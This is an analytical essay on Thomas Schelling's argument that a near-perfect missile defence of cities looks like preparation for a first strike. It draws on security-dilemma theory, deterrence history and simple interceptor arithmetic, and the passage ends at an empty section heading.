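# Schelling's argument that a perfect missile defence looks like preparation for a first strike

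## Nuclear retaliation, the security dilemma and the claim to be tested

Missile defence means weapons that shoot down incoming ballistic missiles or their warheads. In the 1960s and 1970s it was usually called ABM, for anti-ballistic missile. According to a long-standing argument in nuclear strategy, a missile defence good enough to protect a whole country could make war more likely, because a rival would see it as preparation for an attack. The argument is usually attributed to Thomas Schelling (1921–2016), an American economist who shared the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics for work on conflict and cooperation.

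Schelling argued that a perfect missile defence looks like preparation for a first strike. The reason is that the country that owns the interceptors also has nuclear missiles. The prospect of retaliation deters it from firing them, and interceptors can stop retaliation. If it had only interceptors, a neighbour that never fired a missile at it would seem to have nothing to fear, because interceptors cannot destroy a city and are useful only against something already in flight.

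### The terms of the argument

A *first strike* is an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them, such as a surprise raid on bombers at their bases. The victim's *retaliatory force*, or second-strike capability, is whatever it can still fire afterwards, such as the missiles on a submarine at sea. *Counterforce* weapons and attacks are aimed at the enemy's weapons rather than its cities. For example, a missile accurate enough to break open a buried silo has counterforce value.

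A ring of interceptors around a capital is an example of missile defence. *Civil defence* protects people without shooting anything down, for instance by sheltering them or moving a city's population into the countryside.

A state makes a *pre-emptive* attack when it thinks the enemy is about to strike, for example when its radar shows what look like missiles and it launches before they land. It makes a *preventive* attack when it expects the military balance to be worse later and prefers to fight now. Schelling (1960), in an essay on accidental war called *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, picked out an example from Pat Frank's novel *Alas, Babylon*. In the novel, a crisis in the Middle East prompts the Soviet leaders to attack, but they also act because they believe their lead in weapons is temporary and the chance will be gone if they wait.

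*Crisis stability* means that neither side gains much by striking first in a crisis, as when each has missile submarines that the other cannot find. *Arms-race stability* means that neither side's purchases push the other to build more. It fails if one country buys a hundred interceptors and its rival buys a hundred missiles to get past them. Schelling pointed out that arms control aimed at preventing surprise attack, and so at crisis stability, might cost more than the arms it replaced, because well-protected forces are expensive.

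### Herz and Butterfield

The idea that one state's protection can alarm another predates the missile. The political scientist John Herz named it in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that when groups live side by side under no common authority, each fears attack and gathers power to escape the power of the others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Since nobody can ever feel entirely safe, a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" sets in, even if no group is an aggressor. Herz saw the atomic standoff of 1950 as only the extreme case of a predicament that societies had faced throughout history.

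The historian Herbert Butterfield arrived at a very similar idea at about the same time, in *History and Human Relations* (1951), but he explained the fear differently. According to Booth and Wheeler's comparison in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008), Herz attributed it to the structure of a world in which groups must "kill or perish", while Butterfield blamed a limit of the imagination, because a government that knows its own motives are peaceful cannot enter into the fear that its weapons arouse in others. Butterfield saw no prospect that statesmen would ever overcome this mutual suspicion. Herz disagreed, according to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, a 2008 article on his thought. If Butterfield was right, a government that builds a missile defence cannot reduce other governments' fear of it by explaining its purpose.

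Booth and Wheeler divide the predicament into two decisions. A government has to judge whether its neighbour's new weapon is for protection or attack, and then choose between responding in kind and offering reassurance. If it responds with threats to a weapon meant for protection, it may create hostility that neither side wanted, and if it trusts a dangerous neighbour, it leaves itself open to coercion. Booth and Wheeler reserve the word "dilemma" for having to make these choices. They call the bad result, in which two states seeking only safety make each other less safe, a "security paradox". Most writers use *security dilemma* more loosely, for any situation in which what one state does to be safer makes another less safe.

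### Schelling and the exposed bomber

Schelling came to nuclear strategy from economics and government service, including work on the Marshall Plan and in the White House. According to the dates in NECSI's *In Memoriam*, he spent five years at Yale before joining both Harvard and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force, in 1958. American deterrence then depended chiefly on bombers based at airfields.

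In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at RAND, examined how exposed American retaliatory forces were to a Soviet attack. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," he wrote. The columnist Joseph Alsop had taken comfort in the number of bases that the Soviets would have to hit, which he put at 400 or more in the NATO countries alone. Wohlstetter replied that this figure was more than ten times too high. Another journalist, Richard Rovere, had supposed that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter even a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the ten bombers stood at ten separate places, in shelters strong enough to survive anywhere outside a bomb's crater, the chance that any one of them would survive the attack was about one in a million.

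Vulnerable bombers made waiting dangerous. Morton Halperin, who wrote *Strategy and Arms Control* with Schelling in 1961, made this point to a student meeting that December, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Necessity of First Strike Increases Threat of War, Halperin Asserts* (1961). Both powers still relied mostly on aircraft, which were defenceless on the ground. The advantage of striking first was so large that a government might feel compelled to attack when waiting a few days would have changed how it saw the situation.

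### Four premises and a conclusion

The case against missile defence shares this concern about whether the ability to retaliate would survive, and adds a new threat to that ability. The argument has the following steps.

1. Peace between nuclear powers rests on each side's power to retaliate after a first strike.
2. A good enough defence removes that power, above all when its owner has struck first.
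3. The adversary cannot tell from the defence whether its owner means to attack.
4. The adversary must therefore prepare for the worst, by building more weapons, by shortening its reaction time or by striking early.

The conclusion is that the defence raises the risk of war whatever its owner intends.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) distinguished the premise about retaliation from the weaker one that nuclear weapons deter because they are terrible. If either side can obliterate the other, the two are evenly matched, but the balance is stable only when neither can destroy the other's ability to strike back. He compared the unstable case to the revolver of the Old West, which let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die. The man who shot first lived, so each had reason to shoot and to suspect that the other was about to. If both had been certain of living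 long enough to fire back with a steady aim, neither would have gained by shooting first. The number of weapons each side has before a war is therefore a poor guide to deterrence. Schelling wrote that 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. The Bank of Sweden's explanation of his Nobel Prize, quoted by Indiana University, credits him with showing that a capacity to retaliate can be "more useful than the ability to resist an attack".

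Schelling did not find mutual terror attractive. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a 1960 essay that the journal *Dædalus* reprinted in 2005, he called steps to stabilise deterrence "a poor second best" compared with a peaceful and disarmed world. His premise describes what keeps the peace between states that already have nuclear weapons and do not trust each other. Anyone who thinks something else keeps the peace, such as caution or having no wish to conquer, will find the rest of the argument much less alarming.

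Wohlstetter's paper lists six hurdles between a retaliatory force in peacetime and a bomb on its target. The force must be affordable and safe to operate from day to day. It must survive the enemy's attack. Its commanders must be able to decide on a reply and pass on the order. The weapons must have the range to reach enemy territory, get through the active defences there (fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, when he wrote) and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation. Missile defence raises the fifth hurdle and civil defence the sixth, while a first strike mainly raises the second. A retaliating country must clear all six, and its enemy can raise several at once. The premise concerns a defence *after* a first strike because the interceptors then face only the weapons that the strike missed. How good a defence must be to count as "good enough" depends on numbers, and a given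 defence may be far too weak to meet the premise.

The claim that the adversary cannot read the owner's purpose is the security dilemma applied to missile defence. Booth and Wheeler give two grounds for it. Weapons are ambiguous, because a shield can be a vital part of an attack by someone who also carries a sword. Governments also cannot fully know what other governments are thinking, and they hide and deceive on these subjects. Missile defence is one of Booth and Wheeler's examples. George W. Bush's administration said that its interceptors would protect the United States against a limited attack from states such as Iran or North Korea. Critics in potential target countries and elsewhere answered that the same shield, with identical hardware, could one day accompany a disarming strike by American nuclear missiles. Yet "cannot tell" is a strong phrase, and Robert Jervis argued in a 1978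 article that how easily defence can be told from offence varies.

Fear then has to lead to action, and the three reactions in the fourth premise carry different dangers. Building more weapons costs money and may do little else. Schelling guessed in 1960 that the American government disliked civil defence partly because it believed a serious programme would open "a new dimension of the arms race", though he added that he was not trying to justify the dislike. Shortening the reaction time is worse. In the same essay he observed that the more each side sees the other designing its forces for sudden attack, the more it is tempted to build a quick-reacting force of its own. *Meteors, Mischief, and War* explains the danger of such forces. Whenever its warning system signals an attack, a country able to launch within fifteen minutes faces an awful choice between firing, which might begin a war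 over a false alarm, and waiting, which might lose it the force. Striking early is the worst of the three reactions, and a government does it when starting a war looks better than suffering the one it expects if it waits.

Schelling's own essay shows why it is too strong to say that a perfect missile defence must look like preparation for a first strike. He thought that in ordinary times an American ability to strike first might do little to frighten the Soviet Union into preventive war, because Soviet leaders had little reason to expect a surprise attack. The danger arose in a crisis or after an accident, when they might believe an attack was coming. On this view, a missile defence could stand for years without provoking anyone and then matter a great deal in a crisis.

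The conclusion also concerns only the likelihood of war, not how many people would die in one. A government might accept a slightly higher chance of war in return for saving most of its population if war came, and much of the case for missile defence depends on that trade-off.

### How much of this is Schelling's

The familiar claim that a perfect missile defence looks like preparation for a first strike is a summary of this reasoning, not a quotation. Schelling did write something similar in *The Strategy of Conflict*, where he described "strike-first" weapons as "a tacit declaration to the enemy that one expects to strike first". He was writing about weapons too exposed to survive an attack, and about weapons so specialised for destroying the enemy's forces before launch that they lose most of their value if their owner waits. An interceptor is neither of these, so extending his remark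 to missile defence requires the further premise that a defence of cities might work well only for a country that had attacked first.

Schelling thought the effect of missile defence depended on circumstances, which he set out in *Arms and Influence* (1966). His 1960 essay on arms stabilisation treats the defence of missile sites as something that could be a gain, since it would make retaliation more secure. The essay is also less pessimistic than the third premise about what an adversary can know. In it, Schelling imagined the United States spending heavily on a better-protected missile force that did not need to react fast. He thought this would calm or alarm the Soviet Union depending on whether Soviet leaders could see that it made them safer too. He expected this to be hard to convey through the noise of a large bureaucracy and a quarrelsome Congress, but wrote that "it is worth trying".

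Schelling nonetheless became associated with the broader doctrine of stability through *mutual vulnerability*, in which each side can devastate the other even after a first strike, as *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a later essay on his ideas, notes. The essay adds that this concept arguably provided the intellectual basis for the 1972 treaty in which Washington and Moscow limited their missile defences. It is fair to attribute to him the premise about retaliation and the account of how fear can bring on an attack, both of which he worked out at length. But the flat assertion that no adversary can ever tell a shield from a preparation for war sounds more like Butterfield.

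## Which weapons count as defensive when peace rests on retaliation

Schelling made his fullest case that peace rests on the power to retaliate in "Surprise Attack and Disarmament", the tenth chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. Measures against surprise attack had become a prominent subject of diplomacy since 1955, when President Eisenhower proposed "open skies", a plan to let the United States and the Soviet Union observe each other's forces from the air. Schelling doubted the view, generally held by officials, that such measures were a possible first step towards getting rid of weapons. A country gains little from a surprise attack if its victim can still retaliate, so the way to prevent one is to protect the weapons the victim would retaliate with, which are the ones that would kill the most people.

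### Two balances of terror

In the late 1950s many people believed that war between nuclear powers was nearly obsolete because it would destroy both sides. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had compared the United States and the Soviet Union to scorpions in a bottle. Wohlstetter listed Winston Churchill, the French writer Raymond Aron and Henry Kissinger among those who held this view, and noted that the diplomat George Kennan thought Americans were obsessed with surprise attack.

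A balance is stable in Schelling's sense only if each side's forces would survive an attack. Two forces of exposed bombers could each destroy the other's country, but the balance between them would be unstable because the side that attacked first might suffer nothing in return.

Schelling's two gunfighters with revolvers are in the position of countries whose bombers are exposed to attack. He imagined the survivor explaining that "He was about to kill me in self-defense", which left no choice but to kill him in self-defence first. This can happen even if neither man wanted a fight. Real gunmen may reason similarly. O'Flaherty and Sethi, in *Peaceable Kingdoms and War Zones*, studied murder as a form of pre-emption in Newark, New Jersey. They found that killings had risen although the number of shootings hardly had, because far more of the shootings were fatal, as one would expect if gunmen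 were afraid of leaving a rival alive to shoot back. A man in a street feud has few ways to make sure that he could shoot back himself, but governments can keep bombers in the air and put missiles underground or under the sea.

Surviving weapons deter an attacker only if it also expects the victim to fire them. The philosopher Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence*, argues that a country which has suffered a nuclear attack would have no rational motive to retaliate, even if it considered only its own interest, because destroying the enemy's cities would not bring back its own. An attacker who knows this has reason to doubt the threat. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, held that it need not matter much how badly a threat would hurt the country that makes it, provided the other side believes it. An attacker who relied on Kenny's reasoning would be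 risking its whole population on the victim staying calm and calculating after a nuclear attack. That risk is probably enough to make the threat of retaliation work when a nuclear power is protecting its own territory, but the threat is less convincing when it is meant to protect another country.

### Weapons that can only hurt people

If peace depends on retaliation, weapons usually called offensive can count as defensive, and vice versa. Schelling wrote that a weapon that can kill people but cannot damage the other side's striking force is "profoundly defensive" because it gives its owner no incentive to strike first. Firing it first would leave all the enemy's missiles intact and make their launch nearly certain. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wrote that inflicting suffering "gains nothing and saves nothing directly" and can only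 make people behave so as to avoid it, which means such a weapon is useful only while it remains a threat.

A missile accurate enough to destroy enemy missiles in their silos gives its owner a reason to fire early in a crisis, because it can protect the owner's cities only if it arrives before the enemy has launched. An enemy who knows this has a reason to fire even earlier.

Accuracy matters much more in attacks on weapons than in attacks on people. An average aiming error of two or three miles makes little difference when a large bomb is aimed at a metropolitan area, but an attacker might need several shots to land one close enough to a missile sheltered underground in reinforced concrete. Schelling concluded that moving both sides' missiles farther apart might be useful arms control, even though it would make cities no safer, because the missiles would be less accurate against each other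 at longer range.

Schelling accepted some unpleasant conclusions from this reasoning. He quoted with approval Bernard Brodie, another early nuclear strategist, who thought deterrence might call for "super-dirty bombs", designed to spread as much radioactive fallout as possible, so that an enemy would fear even the few that survived its attack. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* Schelling added that fallout acts too slowly to be much use to an attacker, whose main concern is to limit retaliation.

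### Chicago and the bomber force

The same reasoning applies to defences, including interceptors. Bombers and missiles can be protected far better than cities because they can be hidden, buried or flown. Schelling observed that nobody can hide Chicago, bury it in a blast-proof cavern or keep it ten miles off the ground.

Weapons are also easier to protect than cities because partial success is enough. Schelling thought that a 50% chance of saving Chicago from a multi-megaton bomb would be discouraging, and he doubted that the United States could do even that well. If the enemy responds by sending three bombs, and the defence has an independent 50% chance of stopping each one, the city escapes only one time in eight. But if a defence saved half of a large bomber force, the surviving bombers could retaliate, and that threat might be more than enough to deter the attack.

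Forcing the enemy to send more weapons also has different effects when the defence protects cities and when it protects bombers. If defending Chicago obliges the enemy to triple its attack, the result may simply be a larger attack. If defending the bombers does so, the attacker has to get three times as many aircraft or missiles past the warning system unnoticed, which may appreciably reduce its chance of preventing retaliation. Schelling also worked out that the force the attacker needs grows faster than the force it is trying to destroy.

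Schelling later used a more everyday comparison in *Arms and Influence*, in a passage that the blog Isegoria reprinted in *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026). A city with only a few bullet-proof vests, he wrote, should probably give them to the police and let the people draw their security from a police force that nobody can easily destroy. By his account, American planners had already accepted this reasoning. The alarm about vulnerability that began around 1957 was about the Strategic Air Command's bombers, not women and children, and it led the United States to replace the large, exposed Atlas missile with Minuteman missiles in hardened silos and Polaris missiles in submarines.

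Comparing the retaliatory force to police officers in vests makes it seem more protective than it is. Unlike an officer, who can stop a robbery in progress, a missile in a silo cannot stop a warhead on its way to Chicago. If deterrence fails, the population will have gone undefended for nothing.

This argument distinguishes two purposes of missile defence. Interceptors around missile sites protect a country's ability to retaliate, while interceptors around cities protect its population from retaliation. In 1960 Schelling counted the defence of missile sites as a possible reason to continue nuclear tests, if more testing would make it feasible. In *Arms and Influence* he wrote that the effect of missile defence on stability depends partly on which of the two purposes it serves better. His objection to a perfect missile defence applies to defending cities, so a country that defended only its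 missile silos could fully accept it.

### Hoping that submarines stay hidden

Schelling thought missile submarines would be reassuring if nobody could find them, even though their ability to approach an enemy's coast unseen makes them sound menacing. Their owner could still retaliate after an attack, and so could wait rather than strike first. He wanted both sides to have enough of them. An American advantage would be less useful than it seemed, because Soviet leaders who feared for their own missiles might attack to avoid losing them. The United States would therefore have to worry about the vulnerability of Soviet forces as well as its own.

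The US Navy was trying hard to learn how to detect submarines. Schelling accepted that it had to, because the Soviet Union might find a method first and because the research would help American submarines hide. But he hoped the Navy would fail. He compared the two governments to partners in an agreement who distrust each other and so "search like the devil for a loophole" while hoping that none exists.

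Secrecy, like some weapons, can become defensive when peace rests on retaliation. Hiding one's forces looks aggressive, and the open-skies plan treated openness as a cure for suspicion. But Schelling noted that once missiles were accurate enough to destroy any target that could be located, a retaliatory force might have to rely on concealment, and inspectors would then give away its position. They could also reveal too much about its condition. Hurricane winds once disabled a very large share of the B-36 bombers, then the main American retaliatory force. An enemy could do little with the general knowledge that such things happened, but inspectors at the airfields would have told it exactly when they had happened and whether it had a few days in which to attack.

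### The exchange of hostages

Schelling thought all this would seem less strange to a reader who recognised the balance of terror as a modern version of an old institution, the exchange of hostages between rulers who distrusted each other. His 1960 essay lists other precautions such rulers took, including drinking wine from the same glass, meeting in public so that neither could massacre the other, and deliberately exchanging spies so that each would receive reliable information. With nuclear missiles, a government can hold the other side's women and children at risk while they stay at home, thousands of miles away. Schelling therefore described the balance of terror as an understanding backed by "a total exchange of all conceivable hostages".

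If cities are compared to exchanged hostages, a government that defends its cities is taking its hostages back, though its motives may be good. A king who brought his son home from a rival's court might only have missed the boy, but the rival would still have lost his security for the king's good behaviour while his own son remained in the king's hands. Cities are also easier to take back than the old hostages were. A king could not recover his son without the rival's consent or a fight, whereas a government can protect its cities by building a defence on its own territory, if it can build one that works. An interceptor cannot harm anybody on the ground, but if it protects cities, it reduces the punishment that its owner must expect, as an accurate missile also does.

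Schelling did not draw this conclusion about missile defence in the chapter, and in a footnote he warned against drawing it too quickly even about shelters. He wrote that the implications of the hostage idea for civil defence also depend on other contingencies, including limited war, mischief by a third party and retaliation on less than a massive scale. Shelters might save many lives in a limited war or if a small power fired a few missiles, but give little protection against a full Soviet reply. The same reservation seems to apply to a small missile defence, because protecting a few people out of a hundred million would not remove the threat of retaliation that keeps the peace.

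Schelling later spoke more favourably of vulnerability. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2013) quotes him praising the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences: "Most of what we call civilization depends on reciprocal vulnerability." The same post adds that both governments kept building counterforce weapons anyway.

The comparison with hostages also shows what is morally wrong with the arrangement, if anything is. An essay in the *Virginia Quarterly Review* calls the distinction between military and civilian targets crucial to the just-war tradition. That tradition allows attacks on armed forces but forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, so it permits no use of Schelling's "profoundly defensive" weapon. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan sets out the usual argument, which is that using nuclear weapons would be wrong, that it is wrong to intend even conditionally what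 it would be wrong to do, and that nuclear deterrence involves such an intention. Germain Grisez concluded in *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, a lecture from about 1982, that everyone who shares the intention should repent and help to dismantle the deterrent at once, whatever the Soviet Union might then do. Kenny saw little moral difference between the country that attacks first and the one that retaliates.

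Schelling was concerned with how enemies could strike a bargain in a world with no court to enforce agreements. He thought exchanging hostages might be the only way, though he granted that one might not want to exchange "quite that many hostages" with this particular enemy. Even if Grisez is right that a government must not keep the peace this way, retaliation could still keep it, and the premise claims only that it does. Those who accept the moral objection have a strong reason to want protection for people instead, whatever strategic difficulties that brings.

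In June 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the main objective in a nuclear war should be to destroy the enemy's forces, not its population. According to Anne-Marie Slaughter's introduction to the 2020 edition of Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, Schelling saw this as extending deterrence into the war, since living Russians and undamaged Russian cities would be among the most valuable things the United States had to bargain with. But the strategy needs weapons that can destroy missiles and bombers, and those weapons give each side a reason to strike first.

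### Weapons that fit neither type

Schelling's pure cases are an inaccurate, very dirty bomb on a vehicle that no enemy could destroy and, at the other extreme, his "strike-first" weapons. He admitted that most weapons, given reasonable protection, probably lie between the two. They can survive and retaliate, but they could also do serious damage to the enemy's forces if used first. A treaty that abolished every weapon with any value in a first strike might not leave enough to retaliate with. He proposed starting with the worst cases, the weapons that were provocatively exposed.

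Even these judgements do not last. In the 1960 essay, Schelling warned that a satellite launched to give friendly warning might look like a targeting aid a year later. He also suggested that extremely accurate guidance, which seemed to favour the attacker, might turn out to be the main hope for mobile missiles that were hard to attack.

Later weapons supported Schelling's argument. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, by the historian Francis Gavin, lists the Trident D-5, a submarine missile, among the counterforce systems that the United States invested in after the 1972 treaties. An accurate missile on a hidden submarine is well suited both to surviving an attack and to making one. The Soviet SS-20, a medium-range missile aimed at Western Europe, was mobile and hard to destroy. American negotiators had treated these qualities as stabilising, and Soviet officials could point out that the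 missile met the American criteria. Its deployment nevertheless helped to bring on the last great crisis of the Cold War, because West Europeans feared that it would separate their defence from that of the United States. Schelling's test shows whether a weapon gives its owner a reason to strike first, but not whether the people within range will feel safe.

### Allies and limited retaliation

The United States wanted its nuclear weapons to protect Western Europe as well as itself. If neither superpower could disarm the other, an American president who answered a Soviet invasion of Germany with an all-out nuclear attack would invite the destruction of American cities, and Soviet leaders might not believe that he would do it. Schelling summarized the objection as the claim that two invulnerable Strategic Air Commands are "a pair of neutralized SAC's", each useful only for cancelling the other.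 In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the standard statement of a related worry, which scholars now call the stability-instability paradox. It holds that a secure nuclear balance makes smaller conflicts more likely, because neither side fears that they will grow into a nuclear war. Schelling partly conceded this point in *Arms and Influence*, where he remarked that a canoe can be safer than a rowing boat if it makes the passengers more careful.

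Schelling replied in 1960 that secure forces make a threat of unlimited attack less credible but may make a threat of limited nuclear punishment more credible. While forces are vulnerable, a country may mistake even a small nuclear strike for the start of an attempt to disarm it, and may launch everything in response. Once both sides' forces are secure, it would make that mistake only if it believed the attacker was suicidal, so a limited strike carries less risk of an all-out reply. Schelling conceded that such an exchange would not be safe or easy to keep limited, but he argued that it would be safe enough, compared with all-out war, for an enemy to take the threat seriously.

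The idea reached President Kennedy in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, when he read a memorandum by Schelling. The Western powers could not defend West Berlin with conventional forces, and Schelling advised planning for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". Under this plan, the number of nuclear weapons used would matter for the risk it conveyed to Soviet leaders and hardly at all for the targets destroyed. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later called this "a mug's game". He said that if one side used three weapons, the other might use six, and the first would answer with twelve, until somebody decided to exploit the advantages of a first strike.

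Nitze's last step depends on such advantages, which existed in 1961 because American nuclear superiority was still overwhelming. That temptation largely disappears when both sides' forces could survive an attack. Nothing in the scheme determines who stops at six or at twelve, so the rest of his objection stands.

Gavin argues that American governments never fully accepted the premise for this reason. West Germany had to believe that the United States would use nuclear weapons on its behalf, or it might want its own, and the United States could not have convinced it while fully accepting its own vulnerability. Washington therefore kept looking for some nuclear advantage, even if that reduced stability. A defence of American cities would serve the same purpose, because a president whose own cities were safe could more believably threaten nuclear war over Berlin. A government might want such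 a defence without considering an unprovoked attack. But the defence would strengthen a threat to use nuclear weapons first, so an adversary that saw it as a sign of readiness to do so would be partly right.

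## Why missile defence works best after a first strike

In the preface to *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wrote that he had not tried "to support or to depreciate" ballistic missile defences. In a short passage in the book's sixth chapter, "The Dynamics of Mutual Alarm", he wrote that large American or Soviet defences might "preserve or destroy stability", depending on whether they made striking first more or less advantageous. That would depend on how much better they worked against a missile force already disrupted by a surprise attack than against an intact one. It would also depend on whether they protected missiles or cities better, and on whether they drove the other side towards weapons that made speed more urgent in a crisis.

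The second premise is that a good enough defence removes an opponent's power to retaliate, above all after a first strike. The passage contains no figures, but this premise is largely a matter of arithmetic, part of which Schelling had published six years earlier.

### Adding a defence to Schelling's example

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling asked how many missiles an attacker would need to disarm a country. He supposed that the country needed 100 surviving missiles to deter the attack, and that each attacking missile had an even chance of destroying one of the country's missiles. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker must fire just over 200 to leave fewer than 100. If it has 400, one shot at each would leave about 200, so an attacker that cannot see which shots missed has to fire at all 400 again, using more than 800 missiles in total. Against 800 missiles, it needs three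 shots at each, or more than 2,400. In general, disarming a force of N missiles takes roughly N × log₂(N/100) shots.

This arithmetic can reverse the usual case for disarmament. If a treaty allows each side 200 missiles, either side can almost disarm the other, but if it allows 800, an attacker has only a third of what it needs to do so. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), a RAND study of the American and Soviet forces of the time, similarly found that merely cutting the number of weapons did little for stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapon and how each side deployed them mattered more.

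Schelling's example leaves out missile defence. Suppose we add a defence around the attacker's cities that stops 80 per cent of the missiles fired at them. The victim now needs 500 surviving missiles for 100 to get through. With a force of 400, it could get only 80 through even if nobody attacked it first. An attacker facing 800 missiles has to destroy just over 300 of them, which takes just over 600 shots instead of 2,400. If each side has 800 missiles, the attacker goes from being 1,600 short to having almost 200 to spare. To make the attacker need 2,400 shots again, the victim would have to expand its force from 800 missiles to about 1,470.

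An equally good defence has the opposite effect if it protects the victim's missiles. Suppose the victim has 400 missiles and the attacker's cities have no defence. If interceptors stop 80 per cent of the attacking missiles, each missile the attacker fires has only a one-in-ten chance of destroying its target, so the attacker needs to fire more than 5,200 instead of 800.

### What happens when interceptors run out

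A defence that stops a fixed share of any attack weakens retaliation but does not change the relative advantage of striking first. If it stops 80 per cent, 160 missiles get through from a full attack of 800, and 60 from a retaliation by the 300 that survive a first strike, which is the same ratio as without the defence. The advantage grows when the defence has a limited number of interceptors, because only a large attack uses them up.

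Suppose a country has 400 interceptors, each of which can engage one warhead and destroys it with probability 0.8. Its enemy has 800 missiles with one warhead each. If the enemy fires them all, the interceptors destroy 320 and 480 land. If the country strikes first and leaves the enemy with 300, the interceptors can engage them all and only 60 land. Without the defence, 800 would land in the first case and 300 in the second. Striking first therefore reduces the number of warheads that land by a factor of eight with the defence, but by a factor of less than three without it. In general, if I interceptors each work with probability p and the enemy fires N warheads, N − pI land when N is larger than I, and (1 − p)N land otherwise.

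The ratio is a better measure than the number of warheads a country spares itself by going first, which is 500 without the defence and 420 with it. A government that strikes first accepts retaliation as certain, while one that waits is hit only if the enemy attacks. If it cared only about how many warheads landed on its territory, it would strike first once it put the chance of an enemy attack above 300/800, or 37.5 per cent, without the defence, and above 60/480, or 12.5 per cent, with it. The defence therefore makes a first strike look worthwhile on much weaker suspicion. The enemy also has more reason to hurry in a crisis, since it can land 480 warheads if it fires first and only 60 if it waits to be hit.

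The table repeats the calculation for defences of different sizes, with at most one interceptor for each warhead. The defended country would strike first if the estimated chance of an enemy attack were above the figure in the last column.

| Interceptors | Warheads landing from all 800 | Warheads landing from 300 survivors | Chance of attack that would justify striking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 300 | 37.5% |
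| 200 | 640 | 140 | 22% |
| 300 | 560 | 60 | 11% |
| 400 | 480 | 60 | 12.5% |
| 600 | 320 | 60 | 19% |
| 800 | 160 | 60 | 37.5% |
| Perfect and unlimited | 0 | 0 | No gain from striking first |

The temptation to strike first is greatest when a country has about as many interceptors as its enemy would have warheads left after the strike. Interceptors beyond that number mainly help against an attack by the enemy's full force, so the advantage of going first shrinks again.

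All these figures depend on the first strike destroying 500 missiles, which would take about 1,200 shots at Schelling's even odds. If the enemy kept its 800 missiles on submarines that nobody could find, 480 would land whoever fired first, so the side with the 400 interceptors would have no reason to fire first. The danger comes from combining the defence with counterforce weapons.

### Retaliation after a surprise attack

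These numbers might overstate how hard real retaliation would be to stop, because it would be disorganised as well as small. *Weakened retaliation* is the smaller, less coordinated reply that a state can make after a first strike has destroyed part of its force. Fetter (1994), in *Strategic Defenses*, examined how a defence designed for small attacks would perform against weakened retaliation. The US Defense Department was then proposing about 1,000 interceptors in orbit and several hundred more on the ground to stop a limited attack, such as a mad commander launching every missile on one submarine.

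An orbiting interceptor can reach a rising missile only if it is close enough to the launch. If all the missiles leave from one place at once, most of the interceptors are out of range. Launches from submarines scattered across the oceans would put more interceptors within range, and if the submarines did not fire in unison, still more would arrive overhead while the launches continued. Fetter estimated that if the submarines in one patrol area took two to three times as long to fire as a single submarine would, the defence could destroy four to five times as many missiles. With submarines in two or three such areas, it could destroy eight to sixteen times as many as its designers had planned for. A country that has just suffered a surprise attack probably cannot time its launches precisely, as a country striking first can.

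Fetter thought it implausible that the victim could fire a few missiles to use up the interceptors overhead and then send the rest through the gap. The victim would need space-tracking equipment that had survived the attack, and it might have to wait days for the gap to pass over its submarines while the enemy hunted them and filled the gap with new interceptors.

He then estimated how many warheads would survive both a first strike and the defence, assuming that each layer destroyed 90 per cent of the warheads it was designed to engage. About 800 of Russia's 3,000 warheads would survive a surprise attack in peacetime and be usable. The interceptors in orbit would reduce these to 260, and those on the ground would reduce them to 30. For the United States, 1,100 of 3,500 warheads would survive the attack, and the two layers would reduce these to 600 and then 130. The Russian reply could kill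 60 to 100 million Americans without a defence and 5 to 10 million with one, the latter only if Russia aimed at the most crowded cities. Even 30 warheads would cause one of the worst disasters in history, so a rational government would still have strong reason not to attack, even if its defence could stop nearly all the surviving warheads.

The results were very different when both sides had put their forces on alert in a crisis, with more submarines at sea and half the bombers ready to take off. About 540 Russian warheads would then get through, enough to kill 50 to 100 million people. Fetter thought this should be a powerful deterrent, though he expected military planners to find it uncomfortably small, because they assume the worst about their own weapons and the best about the enemy's. The defence therefore weakens retaliation most after a surprise attack, which most analysts considered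 implausible, and less in a crisis, when leaders are most likely to think about striking first. This counts against the more alarming versions of the argument, at least for countries that can put their forces on alert in time.

### Bombers and low trajectories

In Fetter's crisis estimate, bombers deliver more than half of the retaliation because the interceptors cannot stop them. A missile defence gives the other side a reason to rely more on bombers. Schelling's list of weapons that a defence might encourage included low-flying aircraft, larger missiles and weapons in orbit.

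It is hard to judge whether this would be dangerous. Many analysts have considered bombers more stabilising than missiles because they take hours to reach their targets, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack. But in the same chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling pointed out that bombers that take off on warning cannot stay in the air indefinitely. If recalled, they return short of fuel, with tired crews and no longer synchronised. They are then less ready than before they left, so a country that depended on them would be weakest just after a false alarm.

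Chrzanowski (1991), in *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability*, warned that submarines might fire missiles on unusually low trajectories that would reach bomber bases before the aircraft could take off. He thought this threat could become more real if a country relied too much on bombers for retaliation. Fetter lists the same trajectories among the ways to evade a missile defence. If one country builds interceptors and its rival responds with both bombers and low-trajectory missiles, the first country may copy the missiles and threaten the rival's bombers.

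Interceptors in orbit could also be used in the first strike itself. Fetter noted that they would be very effective weapons against satellites, including those that warn of an attack or carry orders to the retaliatory force. Russia might fear losing both the means to order retaliation and many of the missiles to carry it out.

### If nothing gets through

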